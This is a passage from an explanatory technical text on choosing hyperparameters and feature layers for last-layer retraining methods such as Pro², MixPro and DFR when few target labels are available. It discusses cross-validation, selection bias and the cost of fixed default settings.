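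The settings searched for Pro² also nearly include plain retraining, because the largest number of directions, 1,024, keeps every feature. The two would match exactly if every direction had length 1, because the penalty on the squared weights would then also be the same.

With a large validation set, Pro² should therefore rarely do much worse than plain retraining, because the search can select a setting close to it. This fits the results on minority-only targets, where Pro² trailed by at most about a point. With only a few validation labels, the search may fail to select that setting when it would work better. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Xue and colleagues, no such setting was available, because 1,024 directions cover only half of that network's 2,048 features.

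Choosing settings on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Uselis and Oh did this when they measured how much information each layer holds, and they describe the results as upper bounds. Suppose every setting has a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 500 examples. The best of 12 independent settings would appear to reach about 83%, and the best of 84 about 84%. So an earlier layer could score slightly higher than the last one even if it is no better.

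A separate comparison with other methods used all the target labels for fitting and the accuracy on those same examples for choosing settings. This avoids using the test set, but a probe with more features than examples can often fit its training data perfectly whichever layer it uses, so training accuracy may not help in choosing between layers.

### Cross-validation on the few labels

Xue and colleagues call the large validation set "hypothetical", because someone with only a few target labels would not have one. They tested two-fold cross-validation as a replacement. With two labels per class, it works as follows:

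1. Split the target examples into two halves, each with one example per class.
2. For each setting, fit the classifier using one half and test it on the other, then swap the halves.
3. Average the two results, and choose the setting with the highest average.
4. Fit the final classifier with that setting on all the target examples.

They ran this on UrbanCars, bFFHQ, VLCS, Terra Incognita and Office-Home, but not Waterbirds. Accuracy was lower than with tuning on a large validation set, mostly by less than 10%, and MixPro was still the best method. They do not say whether the other methods ranked in the same order.

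A loss of up to 10% is still large compared with MixPro's average lead of about 4 points. When labels are scarce, poorly chosen settings can therefore hurt performance as much as choosing the wrong method.

The number of labels available for cross-validation also varies widely between datasets. With two labels per class, the two datasets with group shifts, UrbanCars and bFFHQ, have the fewest, at four each. VLCS has 10, Terra Incognita has 20, and Office-Home, with 65 classes, has 130. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is roughly 20 points with four labels, 13 with 10, 9 with 20 and 3.5 with 130.

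Each half also has fewer examples than the final fit, so cross-validation tends to favour settings suited to a smaller sample. This hardly matters for MixPro in the worked example. With a strong source shortcut, a mixing weight of 0.3 is the best of the five for two target labels and close to the best for four.

A bigger problem is that cross-validation cannot correct a misleading sample. If all four birds happened to be on matching backgrounds, it would favour settings that rely on the source shortcut.

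Choosing a layer this way would be difficult too. With 15 Waterbirds images, an accuracy estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points, while using an earlier layer raised measured worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points. Uselis and Oh tested smaller selection sets, but only on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10C, which have no minority groups, so it is unclear how much of the few-shot gain on group shifts would remain without the other 517 labels.

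### Fixed settings

Another option is to fix the settings in advance. The worked example can show how much this might cost. Take four target labels and source data in which 95% of birds are on a matching background. For Pro², assume that every direction has length 1 and that all directions after the second contain only noise. Accuracy on a balanced target is then:

| Method | Settings | Accuracy at each setting | Average |
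|---|---|---|---|
| MixPro | target weight of 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 82% / 86% / 86% / 83% / 79% | 83% |
| Pro² | 1 / 4 / 16 / 64 / 256 / 1,024 directions | at most 68% / 92% / 92% / 91% / 89% / 83% | at most 86% |

Plain retraining reaches 77% here, so choosing one of MixPro's five weights at random would be about 6 points better on average. A random choice of setting for Pro² could do better still, but Pro² with a single direction would do worse than plain retraining. In this example, both methods therefore provide much of their benefit without any validation labels, as long as the choice avoids the worst settings.

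Knowing something about the shift can help in choosing settings, since a single direction makes sense only when the target closely resembles the source. For MixPro, a weight of 0.5 was within 3 points of the best tested value in all three versions of the worked example, which varied the number of labels and the strength of the shortcut. The gap may be larger on real data.

Penalties may also need little tuning, since LaBonte and colleagues did almost as well on Waterbirds with a fixed penalty as DFR did with a tuned one. Their SELF method needed only six Waterbirds images for tuning. At 80% accuracy, an estimate from six images has a standard error of about 16 points, so the most likely explanation is that most of the settings they tried worked about equally well.

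The safest default layer in a ResNet is layer 7, just before the final averaging step. The next table shows how three fixed layer choices would have worked in Uselis and Oh's tests of a ResNet-18 on corrupted photographs, with plentiful target labels for fitting. Each figure is the change in accuracy compared with the last-layer features.

| Fixed choice | CIFAR-10C | CIFAR-100C |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | +4.3 points | −13.6 points |
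| Layer 6 | +5.4 points | −1.3 points |
| Layer 7 | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |

Layer 7 helps slightly on both datasets. Someone who had seen only the CIFAR-10C results would naturally have chosen layer 6, but it does worse than the last layer on CIFAR-100C, even though both datasets have the same kinds of corruption.
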